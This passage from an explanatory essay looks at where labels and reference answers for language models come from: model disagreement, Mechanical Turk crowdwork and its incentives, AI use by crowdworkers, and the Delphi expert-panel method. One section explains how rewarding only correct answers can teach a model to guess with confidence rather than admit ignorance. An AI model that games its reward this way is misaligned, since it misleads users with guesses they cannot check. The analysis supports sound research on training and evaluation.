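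Rhodes concedes that some of the disputed conditions are "genuinely grey", meaning that reasonable people would disagree about them and there is no right label. Rhodes argues that this is another reason not to trust a single model's confident label. Rhodes also argues that ambiguity cannot explain most of the disagreement, because the models contradicted one another confidently. This second argument is weak because the instructions forbade hedging. When the disputed conditions were reworded without changing their meaning, GPT-4o changed 44% of its labels, compared with 7% for clear conditions. This shows that its labels are unreliable, but an undecided person might waver in the same way.

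Most of the reference labels for the regulations also came from a language model. When one person sorted 53 FINRA rules instead, the models agreed with each other about as rarely, but this time all four erred mainly on the side of caution. The evidence that the models disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence about which way they err. The models were old by October 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

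### From checkable questions to the rest

No one has convincingly shown that training on proofs and code makes models more truthful about everything else. If it did, the limits of checking would matter much less. It might, because a model that has learned to look for mistakes in a proof could do the same with an argument about history. But rewarding correct answers can also teach a model to guess. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, which is better than admitting ignorance. In mathematics, a checker can reject the wrong guesses, but a user who asks about the causes of a war has no such checker and receives the guess.

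Rhodes offers tentative evidence that the effects can be bad. A small reasoning model trained on a larger model's output called 30% of a set of open-ended tasks checkable, although assessing replies to them takes judgement. The share was 50% for mathematical tasks and zero for writing tasks. Rhodes suggests that this training taught the model that mathematics has checkable answers, and that the model wrongly extended this to the quality of any reply about mathematics. But the study did not compare the model with a copy that lacked this training, and it did not measure truthfulness.

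In a better experiment, researchers would train one copy of a model on checkable problems and give another copy the same amount of training on something else. They would then ask both copies questions on subjects far from mathematics and code, with answers that the researchers could find out but the models could not look up, such as the results of unpublished experiments or events in the following months. They would count false statements and admissions of ignorance separately, since a model can avoid falsehoods by refusing to answer.

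A copy could also make fewer false statements because it knows more, rather than because it is more truthful. To tell these apart, the researchers could include questions that both copies answer correctly when asked plainly, then ask them again as a user who clearly hopes for a different answer. If the copy trained on checkable problems made fewer false statements without becoming less useful, and the result held for several families of models, that would be strong evidence that truthfulness carries over to other factual questions. The evidence would not extend to questions of value, because the researchers would have no correct answers to check the responses against.

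## What paid crowdworkers supply

Many questions can't be settled by a program, measurement or document, so developers have to ask people. For two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk was one of the cheapest places to ask. Companies and researchers used the website to pay strangers to do small tasks. In Amazon's example, someone who wants 10,000 images sorted into categories splits the job into 10,000 tasks so that hundreds of people can work on it at once.

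### A labelling job from both sides

The requester wrote the instructions, set the pay, and decided who could take part and how many workers would label each item. Many requesters asked for workers from a particular country or with a high approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters had accepted. Some also set their own qualification test.

To catch careless workers, a requester could mix in questions with known answers. Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* describes a task with 20 photos to screen for inappropriate content, five of which the requester has already judged. Three workers do each task, and a worker's answers on the other 15 photos count only if at least four of the five match the requester's. With yes-or-no answers, someone who guesses at random passes this check 19% of the time, while a careful worker who is right about 90% of photos fails it 8%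 of the time. On a borderline photo, the check measures only whether the worker shares the requester's opinion.

Extra labels were expensive. Amazon's *Pricing* lists a fee of 20% on top of the workers' pay, and another 20% if ten or more people did the same task. At 5 cents a label, three labels for each of 10,000 photos cost $1,800 and ten labels cost $7,000. SPSP's *Mechanical Turk Quadruples Survey Fees* (2015) quotes an email from that year in which Amazon told requesters that less than 0.3% of tasks had ten or more workers, and that most of these were surveys and market research.

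Workers chose from a list of tasks, and a timer started when they accepted one. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, the requester then had 30 days to approve the work and pay for it, or reject it and pay nothing. Amazon took no part in the decision, so a worker who thought it unfair could only write to the requester. At 5 cents a photo, a worker had to judge one every 12 seconds to earn $15 an hour, not counting time spent looking for tasks. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, cite research from 2018 that put median earnings at $1.77 an hour.

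### How fear of rejection shapes the answers

A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which often mattered more than the lost payment. Suppose a worker has 1,000 approvals and no rejections, and then one requester rejects a batch of 50 tasks. The worker's approval rate falls to 95.2%. Huang and colleagues recommend that requesters require 98%, and the worker would need another 1,450 approvals in a row to return to that rate.

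Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) report in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* that some requesters rejected work en masse when the results were not what they expected, which hurt good workers along with bad ones. They attribute some of these cases to requesters who wrote incomplete instructions or paid too little. Amazon advised requesters to reject only work that showed no effort, and warned in *Approving and rejecting work* that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating".

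Huang and colleagues surveyed workers through Mechanical Turk. They discarded 59 of the 207 replies as spam or incomplete, which suggests that requesters were also buying some unusable data. Of the remaining workers, 22.4% said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they answered too quickly, and 41.5% said that when a task had a minimum time, they did something else until it passed. All the respondents lived in the United States and were among the first to see the survey, so the percentages may not hold for other workers.

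Workers who fear having their work rejected have a reason to give the answer they think the requester wants. Munir and colleagues call this "performative alignment" and say it is particularly common in poorer countries, where the threat of losing pay leads workers to suppress their own cultural knowledge.

The incentive is easiest to see when pay depends on agreement. Suppose three workers judge whether a message is abusive, and the requester pays only those who match the majority. One worker finds the message abusive but expects 70% of other workers to disagree. To be paid, this worker needs at least one of the other two to give the same answer. The chance of that is 51% if the worker answers "abusive" and 91% if the worker answers "not abusive".

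Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, from a version of the software that Amazon retired in 2019, describes how requesters could automatically approve or reject work according to how often a worker agreed with the others. In its example, three workers describe a piece of clothing. One writes "sweater" where the other two write "coat", and another writes "green" where the other two write "blue". Both of these workers get an agreement score of 66%, so neither would have been paid if the cut-off were 70%.

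Under such a rule, a label partly records what the worker expects other people to say. The worker's own view of the abusive message is lost before anyone counts the labels, so the developer cannot recover it by keeping every label instead of only the majority label. The same applies to facts. A worker who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania but expects most people to answer Philadelphia has a reason to answer Philadelphia too.

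Requesters cannot simply approve everything, though. *Boomerang* (2019), which describes a reputation system for crowdsourcing, warns that workers exploit requesters who never reject anything by sending them low-quality work. Huang and colleagues suggest paying workers to take a qualification test before the main job, so that requesters can screen out careless workers and have less reason to reject work later.

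### The end of Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), closed permanently on 30 September. Amazon also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth, its tool for labelling training data. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure. According to Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk Is Closing* (2026), workers in more than 200 countries had about a month's notice. Prolific, a marketplace popular with academic researchers, is still running. Developers also continue to use data sets that Mechanical Turk workers labelled years ago.

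The companies behind the leading models had already moved much of their labelling elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it hired contractors for InstructGPT. In 2025, Mercor, a company that recruits people such as doctors, lawyers and bankers to train and test models, said it had more than 30,000 experts earning over $85 an hour on average. That September, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. The shift is clearly large, but developers do not publish what share of their labels comes from specialists. They still need ordinary people for some questions, such as whether an explanation is easy to follow.

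### What crowds do well

Crowdworkers are good at tasks that most adults can do without training. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2008 experiment by Rion Snow and colleagues with persuading many language researchers to use crowds. Snow's team gave Mechanical Turk workers five language tasks that experts had already done. In one, the workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and decided whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority answer differed from the experts' on only one passage, where the experts were wrong.

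Deciding whether one sentence followed from another was harder. The majority answer from ten workers matched the reference answer just under 90% of the time, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such pairs. On average, it took four workers to match one expert at rating the emotions in newspaper headlines.

Crowds also make relatively few mistakes when they identify everyday objects in photographs. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to test models, were wrong. They used a program to flag suspicious labels, then asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge those images again. The true figure could be higher, because they did not recheck labels the program had not flagged. Even so, labels that are right more than nine times in ten are good enough for many purposes,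 though not for ranking two models that differ by one percentage point.

### Crowds as fact-checkers

More surprisingly, crowds can do well at judging the news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Each person rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles in full.

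Allen and colleagues then formed small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and averaged each group's ratings. When groups had a little more than ten people, their averages correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. Allen and colleagues estimated the cost at about 90 cents an article, so a platform could afford to check far more articles this way than by hiring professionals.

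The fact-checkers set a fairly low bar, however. The average correlation between any two of them was 0.62, and all three gave the same verdict on only about half the articles. The comparison also favours the crowd, because an average of three people contains fewer individual quirks than one person's ratings and is therefore easier to match. If the correlation between pairs is r, a fourth fact-checker of the same kind should correlate with the average of the other three at

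r√3 / √(1 + 2r)

For r = 0.62, this is about 0.72. A crowd that reaches 0.62 is therefore still a little less informative than one more professional.

Agreement with fact-checkers is also only indirect evidence of truth. It is good evidence here because the fact-checkers had investigated the articles and the crowd had not, so the two groups could hardly have copied each other. But they could still have made the same mistakes. Allen and colleagues found that participants who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more often. Democrats may have been better at spotting false stories in this sample, or the fact-checkers may have leaned Democratic. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because the fact-checkers' ratings were its only standard of accuracy.

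People who read only a headline and an opening sentence must rely mostly on whether the story sounds plausible. This works for most news but fails for true stories that sound absurd and false ones written to sound ordinary. Balancing the groups politically also depends on workers describing themselves honestly. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% of workers said questions about their age would lead them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. The survey did not report a figure for party preference, but workers have no obvious reason to be franker about that.

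### Where crowds fail

Crowds do badly when a question requires specialist knowledge. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in each field answered 65% correctly. Highly educated people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Since the non-experts were better educated and better paid than most crowdworkers, an ordinary crowd would be unlikely to do better.

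Crowds also fail on popular misconceptions. In a telephone survey published in 2011 by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, 63% of Americans agreed that memory works like a video camera, an idea that memory researchers reject. Simons and Chabris later repeated the survey on Mechanical Turk and got broadly similar results after adjusting for age and other differences between the samples. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority of five randomly chosen people from the telephone survey would endorse the statement 73% of the time, so collecting more labels would make the majority answer more likely to be wrong.

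Fluent writing can also hide problems from crowdworkers. In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers short texts and asked whether a person or a language model had written each one. The workers were right 58% of the time when the model was GPT-2, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it was the stronger GPT-3. Brief training raised their accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% at best. Many workers paid more attention to grammar and style, where newer models have few noticeable flaws, than to content.

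That experiment tested whether people could recognise a machine's writing, not whether they could find its factual errors. Marzena Karpinska and colleagues came closer to testing judgements of quality by having workers and English teachers rate stories by GPT-2 and by people. The teachers rated the human stories higher, while the workers could not tell the two apart until they saw them side by side. A worker with 12 seconds for each item and no second text for comparison has little chance of noticing a wrong date in a well-written paragraph.

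### A model of what the crowd said

Developers have no expert answers to check the crowd's against on some questions. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi (unrelated to the Delphi method), a model that judged the morality of any situation a user typed in. Liwei Jiang and colleagues had trained it on about 1.7 million examples of moral judgements, mostly by American crowdworkers. Many of the situations came from Reddit and a newspaper advice column. The model rated helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

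In the institute's tests, people who checked Delphi's answers approved of 92.1% of them. But users soon found bad answers, including one that they should commit genocide if it would make everybody happy.

The genocide answer was a failure even by the institute's own standard, since very few crowdworkers would have given it. Jiang and colleagues could correct it with more examples, which would make the model better at predicting the crowd's answers. But such a model can at best predict what its labellers would say. A model trained in the same way on the judgements of white Southerners in 1850 would have had to defend slavery to get a perfect score. Jiang and colleagues called their approach descriptive, meaning that the model's answers describe how people judge rather than how they ought to judge. But a user who asks whether something is wrong and gets the reply "it's wrong" will probably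 take it as an answer to the question, not as a poll result.

### Whether the labels are still human

After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, workers could easily have it answer the questions for them, and by the following summer many were doing so. The discussion so far has assumed that they answer the questions themselves.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise abstracts from a medical journal. They trained a detector to distinguish summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed from ones that ChatGPT wrote. Of 46 new summaries, the detector rated 21 as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 as at least 98% likely. These counts are the source of the widely quoted estimate that 33% to 46% of workers used AI. As a check, they also recorded keystrokes, and at the stricter setting the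 detector flagged none of the five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything. But with so few summaries, the margin of error on the lower estimate alone runs from 20% to 45%. The task was also tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), used the same kind of task and detector with 161 workers and again estimated that about a third used AI. A second experiment with 720 workers tested ways to prevent this. Asking people to use their own words made almost no difference. Explicitly telling workers not to use AI and showing them the text as an image they could not copy reduced the estimated share from 28% to 16%. Asking workers whether they had used AI was not very informative, since only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of use admitted it.

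Later estimates of crowdworkers' AI use vary widely. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% had pasted text or pressed too few keys to have typed their answers, despite measures to deter them. This method misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer, and it can't distinguish a chatbot's help from another person's. In surveys of 250 people published in 2026, which also used keystroke data, the share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking participants not to use AI and blocking copying reduced the share but didn't necessarily improve the answers.

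These figures do not form a trend, because the low estimates on Prolific come from surveys and the high ones from summaries, and the researchers used different detectors and deterrents. The 80% figure comes from a study that spread 250 people over several conditions, so it rests on a small number of Mechanical Turk workers. That platform has since closed. Precautions can also make a large difference. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted text. After they blocked pasting and added tests for bots in the main study, 4.7% tried to do so. A few participants who passed every test still gave identical nonsensical answers.

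Nearly all this evidence concerns written answers. A worker who clicks "true" or "answer A is better" leaves no prose for a detector to analyse and hardly any keystrokes. Preference training depends on this kind of label, and these methods cannot measure how many workers ask a chatbot before giving one.

### Better answers, fewer independent judges

AI use sometimes improves the answers, so a developer might not mind it. In the Prolific experiments, summaries that the detector attributed to AI kept 40% of the original's key terms, compared with 31% for the others. In the 2025 keystroke study, the suspected cheaters outscored the other participants by as much as 1.5 standard deviations, a very large gap. But the summaries attributed to AI were also much more alike.

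Asking several people helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose nine people who work alone each label a statement correctly 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 95% of the time. Now suppose five of them submit the answer of the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time. The average accuracy of the individual labels rises from 75% to 83%. But the five identical answers always form the majority, so the majority's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%.

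The usual quality checks would not reveal this, because the workers agree with one another more often than before and do better on the hidden questions. Dawid and Skene's weighting would give the chatbot's users even more influence. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that researchers can no longer treat careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data, since AI agents now pass nearly all conventional checks.

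For some purposes, even good AI answers can't replace human ones. If a developer wants to know whether people find a joke offensive, a chatbot's prediction is not a substitute for asking them. The chatbot is especially likely to miss unusual reactions, which may be the reason for asking a crowd.

### Approving the machine's suggestion

Some developers have a model propose each label and pay a person to check it. Munir and colleagues conclude from the research they reviewed that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work needed to disagree. They do not give an overall figure for the effect.

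Software suggestions can sway even specialists. In 2021, Ariel Levy and colleagues had 18 clinicians mark medical terms in patients' notes with help from software. The clinicians generally learned when to trust its recommendations. But when the software filled in a full set of suggestions beforehand, they accepted some that were wrong and added fewer terms of their own.

Crowdworkers have a stronger reason to agree with a model's suggestions, because they are paid by the item. At 5 cents a suggestion, someone who approves each one after three seconds earns $60 an hour, while someone who spends 15 seconds checking earns $12. If the model is right 95% of the time, a worker who approves everything is also right 95% of the time, and has a 98% chance of passing a check that requires four correct answers out of five. To find out whether workers are checking, a developer has to plant suggestions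 known to be wrong and count how many the workers reject.

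## What the Delphi method supplies

When a question is too specialised for crowdworkers, a developer can ask experts. But experts also disagree, and if they meet to settle the matter, the most senior or talkative person may get their way. The Delphi method lets experts react to one another's opinions without meeting or knowing who holds which view.

### The procedure

The organiser, usually called the facilitator, first recruits a panel. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend five to 20 people with different kinds of expertise. In the classical version, the panellists list the issues they consider important, and the facilitator turns their lists into a questionnaire. Most facilitators skip this step and write the questions themselves. That is quicker, but the panellists may have to answer questions they think miss the point.

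Each panellist answers the questionnaire alone, often with a number such as a date or a probability. The facilitator sends everyone a summary, typically the median and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. The panellists then answer again. Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, described a version with four questionnaires in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967). He invited anyone whose answer fell outside the quartiles to defend or reconsider it. The facilitator shares these arguments with the panel without naming their authors.

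The rounds end when the answers stop changing much. Rowe and Wright think three rounds of set questions are generally enough, partly because some panellists drop out after every round. The facilitator then takes the median or mean of the final-round answers, giving every panellist equal weight.

Norman Dalkey, who developed the method with Helmer, explained what each feature is for. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, since the people who talk most in a meeting are not reliably the ones who know most. Controlled feedback keeps out what Dalkey called noise, meaning talk that serves the speakers' interests rather than solving the problem. Taking a median or mean reduces the pressure to conform, because the exercise can finish without everyone agreeing, and the answers of panellists who never give way still count towards the result.

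Dalkey found it refreshing that anonymous panellists could share responsibility for the answer. The drawback is that nobody's reputation suffers if they answer carelessly.

### Seven experts and an atomic attack

*How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the Delphi method to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation were testing how well groups of experts could predict. In one of these experiments, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to estimate how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

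Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their final answers ranged from 167 to 360. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described their aim as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. They had brought the seven experts' estimates closer together, but could not tell whether the estimates had also moved closer to the right number, because the attack never took place. To find out whether the method made people more accurate, RAND needed questions with known answers.

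### Dalkey's experiments with students

By the late 1960s, Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies were complete, under way or in preparation. In 1968, he and his colleagues finally tested the method on a large scale. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac-style questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. The best were wrong by an average factor of about 1.6 and the worst by a factor of about eight.

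In a typical experiment, a group answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of its answers, and answered again. Across eleven groups and 220 questions, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. Where the median changed, it improved 64% of the time. The improvement was small, but it is unlikely to be luck, because no group had more changes for the worse than for the better. When a group's first median was very accurate, changes tended to make it worse.

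The students might have improved simply because they had a second chance to think. Dalkey tested this by asking two groups to answer again without seeing feedback. One group's median improved on nine questions and worsened on nine, and the other's improved on four and worsened on seven. The median of a comparison group that saw feedback improved on eight and worsened on five. This suggests the feedback helped, though with only 20 questions per group the evidence is weak.

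Dalkey also compared questionnaires with discussion. He divided ten graduate students into two groups of five. Each group discussed ten of the 20 questions and answered the other ten through four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaires produced the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on seven. A split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good, and Dalkey acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant.

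Other comparisons gave similar results. In a second experiment, Dalkey gave 23 people feedback and then had them discuss the questions in groups of two or three. The feedback improved the overall median on eight questions and worsened it on four, while the discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indices. Students using Delphi were more accurate on 13, and students using any method they liked were more accurate on two. When the Delphi groups later met to discuss some of the indices, their forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases.

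*Group Judgment Technology*, a later project plan led by Dalkey, describes the advantage of anonymous feedback over discussion as slight. Other changes, such as using larger groups and giving the panel more facts, had helped much more. Because people tend to guess too low when they are unsure of a number, Dalkey's team also replaced the median with the 63rd percentile, the value that 63% of the answers fall below. This required no feedback and reduced the average error by about 30% on a logarithmic scale. Showing the students one another's answers would not have revealed their bias towards low numbers, because they shared it.

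### The pull of the median

The students' answers moved closer together much faster than they moved towards the truth. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that most of this convergence happens between the first and second rounds.

Dalkey compared how far people changed their answers with how far they had been from the median and from the correct answer. He described two forces, one pulling people towards the group's median and a much weaker one pulling them towards the truth. The pull towards the truth presumably existed because some people remembered something relevant when they saw that others disagreed.

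An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Five people estimate how many telephones a country has, and the correct answer is 6 million.

| Round | Answers (millions) | Highest minus lowest | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.8, 3, 3, 3, 3.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |

The gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk by 95%, but the median is still half the correct figure. The mean has become less accurate because the two people who guessed high have lowered their answers. Someone who saw only the last round would think the panel was almost certain of the answer.

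Dalkey pointed out that the median cannot change if people merely move towards it; somebody has to cross it. If the person who first said 2 million remembers a relevant fact and switches to 6 million, the five answers become 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9 million, and the median rises to 5 million.

Convergence can improve the mean if the people who know most keep their first answers. Dalkey found that students who kept their first answers were generally more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the correct answer is 6 million. Three well-informed people say 5, 6 and 7 million and don't change their answers, while two others say 1 and 2 million and then both switch to 4 million. The mean rises from 4.2 to 5.2 million. It would become less accurate if the people who kept their answers were wrong and the others moved towards them. Dalkey thought this effect explained only part of the improvement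 he had measured.

These results affect how much a developer should trust agreement. In the first round, before anyone had seen the others' answers, close agreement suggested accuracy. On questions where the students felt most confident, the median was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.15 when their answers were close together and almost five when they were widely scattered. In the second round, the same amount of agreement went with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". He hoped to reduce it by telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, so they would have no median to aim at.

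### Goals and values

Organisations also used Delphi panels to choose their goals, for example by having managers divide 100 points among a company's objectives. Dalkey's experiments did not cover such questions, and he noted that most people saw no clear sense in which a value judgement could be true. Yet managers who had just drawn up a list of objectives seemed to assume that some lists were better than others, since they would hardly accept that any other list was just as good.

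Dalkey therefore asked what would follow if a correct answer existed and the panel was trying to estimate it. The earlier guarantee for medians would apply, so the median would be at least as close to the correct weighting as half the panel. To test the assumption, he proposed checking whether people's answers formed a reasonable pattern instead of scattering arbitrarily, whether feedback brought them closer together, and whether two very similar groups reached similar conclusions.

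A panel could pass all three tests because its members share the same interests. The boards of two tobacco companies might independently rank sales far above their customers' health, and feedback might lead the few dissenters to agree. Passing would show that the answers had a stable source, but that source could be a common upbringing or a common employer.

A developer would learn more from failed tests than from passed ones. Dalkey mentions some evidence that feedback barely changes people's answers when they are stating personal feelings. Managers who converge on a company's objectives may be treating the question as partly factual, since they can learn from one another what the company needs to survive.

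### Sackman's attack and Helmer's reply

Delphi became popular long before anyone had established how well it worked. *Group Judgment Technology* mentions a Japanese government study with 4,000 scientists and engineers, and a survey in which about 40% of roughly 1,000 organisations said they had used the method.

RAND, which invented the Delphi method, also published a critique of it, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, including those of the American Psychological Association. He concluded that conventional Delphi was "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique in principle and probably in practice". He wanted governments and companies to drop it until someone had shown experimentally that it worked.

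Sackman objected that facilitators had no systematic way of choosing experts, and that the experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's. He thought that vague questions produced ambiguous results and that panellists gave snap judgements on complex issues. Researchers then presented the pooled opinions as if they were scientific predictions, usually without checking them against anything independent. He called the panels' agreement "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

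In a review of the Delphi literature, Peter O'Brien reports that Helmer called for more research and accepted many criticisms of the method, but completely rejected Sackman's. O'Brien also cites Twiss, who thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support and owed some of their credibility to RAND's name.

Twiss had a point, since Sackman judged the method mainly by its procedures and did not measure the accuracy of its results. Sackman conceded that the unreliability of most Delphi studies was "suggested, but not proven". Defenders can also argue that he applied the wrong standards. A pollster needs a representative sample to describe a population, whereas a Delphi facilitator chooses panellists for what they know.

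This defence addresses the complaint about sampling, but not the complaint that nobody checked the forecasts. Dalkey's experiments also give some support to the charge of group suggestion, since the students followed the median much more than the truth. Sackman's remark about snap judgements is harder to assess. Dalkey's students did best with about 30 seconds a question, but they had no new information to consider, and he warned against applying that result to more complex estimates.

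### Sixteen comparisons with a simple average

To justify the extra work, Delphi should at least do better than asking the same people once and averaging their answers. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the studies that had tested this. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, and two others showed no real difference. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it was better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured ways of consulting a group.

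The count of 12 to two makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rowe and Wright report in their later chapter that only five of the 12 studies found statistically significant gains, and two of those five may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or its advantage could have been due to chance. The remaining two found an advantage only under certain conditions. The count also doesn't measure how much more accurate Delphi was. On this evidence, Delphi probably improves on a simple average, but usually not by much.

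Anyone recruiting a panel should know that Delphi rounds can make people less accurate on subjects outside their field. In 1971, Marvin Jolson and Gerald Rossow asked computing staff and naval personnel to estimate figures from inside and outside their own fields. Over the rounds, their accuracy rose on questions in their own field and fell on the others. People with little relevant knowledge have no good reason to resist the group's median, even when the others know as little as they do.

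The type of feedback also seems to matter. In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright showed some panellists the average forecast, some the reasons others had given, and some nothing. Those who saw only reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate, and their accuracy improved the most over the rounds. Dalkey had found no benefit from reasons, but his students were guessing at almanac figures and probably had few good reasons to offer. *Group Judgment Technology* reports large improvements when the organisers supplied facts.

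Rowe and Wright therefore recommend sending panellists everyone's reasons along with the average. This makes sense because panellists can assess reasons, while an average only shows them what others think. Sharing reasons also takes the panel more time, which may be why most of the experiments Rowe and Wright reviewed used averages alone.

### Convergence, consensus and the choice of threshold

Many researchers now use Delphi to establish what experts agree on, as well as to forecast. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, note that the resulting consensus serves "as a form of evidence". If a developer uses that consensus as a reference answer, it becomes ground truth for a model.

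Panellists' estimates can converge without the panel reaching a consensus. A panellist may move towards the median because of a good argument, but also to defer to the majority, to avoid writing a justification, or to be finished. The facilitator sees the same change in the numbers in every case, although only in the first has the panellist come to agree with the others.

Agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 8 of 12 doctors, or 67%, approve a reference answer. If two of the four who disapprove drop out, approval rises to 8 of 10, or 80%.

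A facilitator who declares a consensus also has to decide how much agreement is enough, and there is no standard threshold. *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, a Delphi study of public involvement in health research, notes that researchers have used many different criteria. The study's own researchers did not seek consensus, because Delphi has been criticised for forcing it. They gave panellists room to explain their views and looked for areas of conflict as well as agreement.

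Whether a panel reaches a consensus can depend on the threshold chosen. Suppose that 75% of all heart specialists would approve a certain answer, and a facilitator picks 12 of them at random. With a threshold of 75%, nine must approve, and the chance of a consensus is 65%. With a threshold of 80%, ten must approve, and the chance falls to 39%. At 90%, 11 must approve, and the chance is 16%. The specialists' opinions are the same in all three cases. Lowering the threshold from 75% to 70% would make no difference, because eight out of 12 is only 67%.

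Feedback makes the threshold easier to reach. If eight of the 12 approve in the first round, the answer falls short of the 75% threshold. If the facilitator then tells the panel that most members approve, and one doubter gives way, the answer passes. A report that gives only the final vote would not show that the result depended on one person's change of mind.

Wording can have an even larger effect. Rowe and Wright cite an American survey from 1940 in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech. Only 22% said yes when asked whether this extended to letting radicals hold meetings and express their views to the community. With a threshold of 80%, a facilitator would have found a consensus on the first wording and none on the second. Vague questions therefore make it easy to produce agreement, as Sackman had complained.

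A developer can guard against some of this by fixing the wording and the threshold before the panel votes, and by publishing the first-round votes and the number of dropouts. The developer also has to decide what to do with questions that miss the threshold. Discarding them leaves only questions on which experts agree, so a model's score on the test is weak evidence of how it handles the rest.

### Expert panels as a reference for language models

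Researchers have begun to compare language models' answers with those of panels of this kind. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared models with human experts from three earlier studies, in which the experts had answered questions in two rounds under procedures closely related to Delphi. Lorenz and Fritz compared averages and medians, so they did not need a threshold of agreement.

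In one of these studies, published in 2025 by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, security experts estimated how likely someone was to succeed in developing malware with a language model's help, assuming the model could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty. Steve Barrett and colleagues asked nine experts about ten quantities related to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the third study, published in 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level, and 14 sets of answers were usable for the comparison.

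Murray's study shows how much such a reference can depend on which experts are recruited. Its two expert panels gave estimates that differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by only 5.0 points, so a developer who recruited only the other panel would have given the same model a much worse score. Lorenz and Fritz sensibly treat the human estimates as a point of comparison, not as the truth.

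### Panels made of language models

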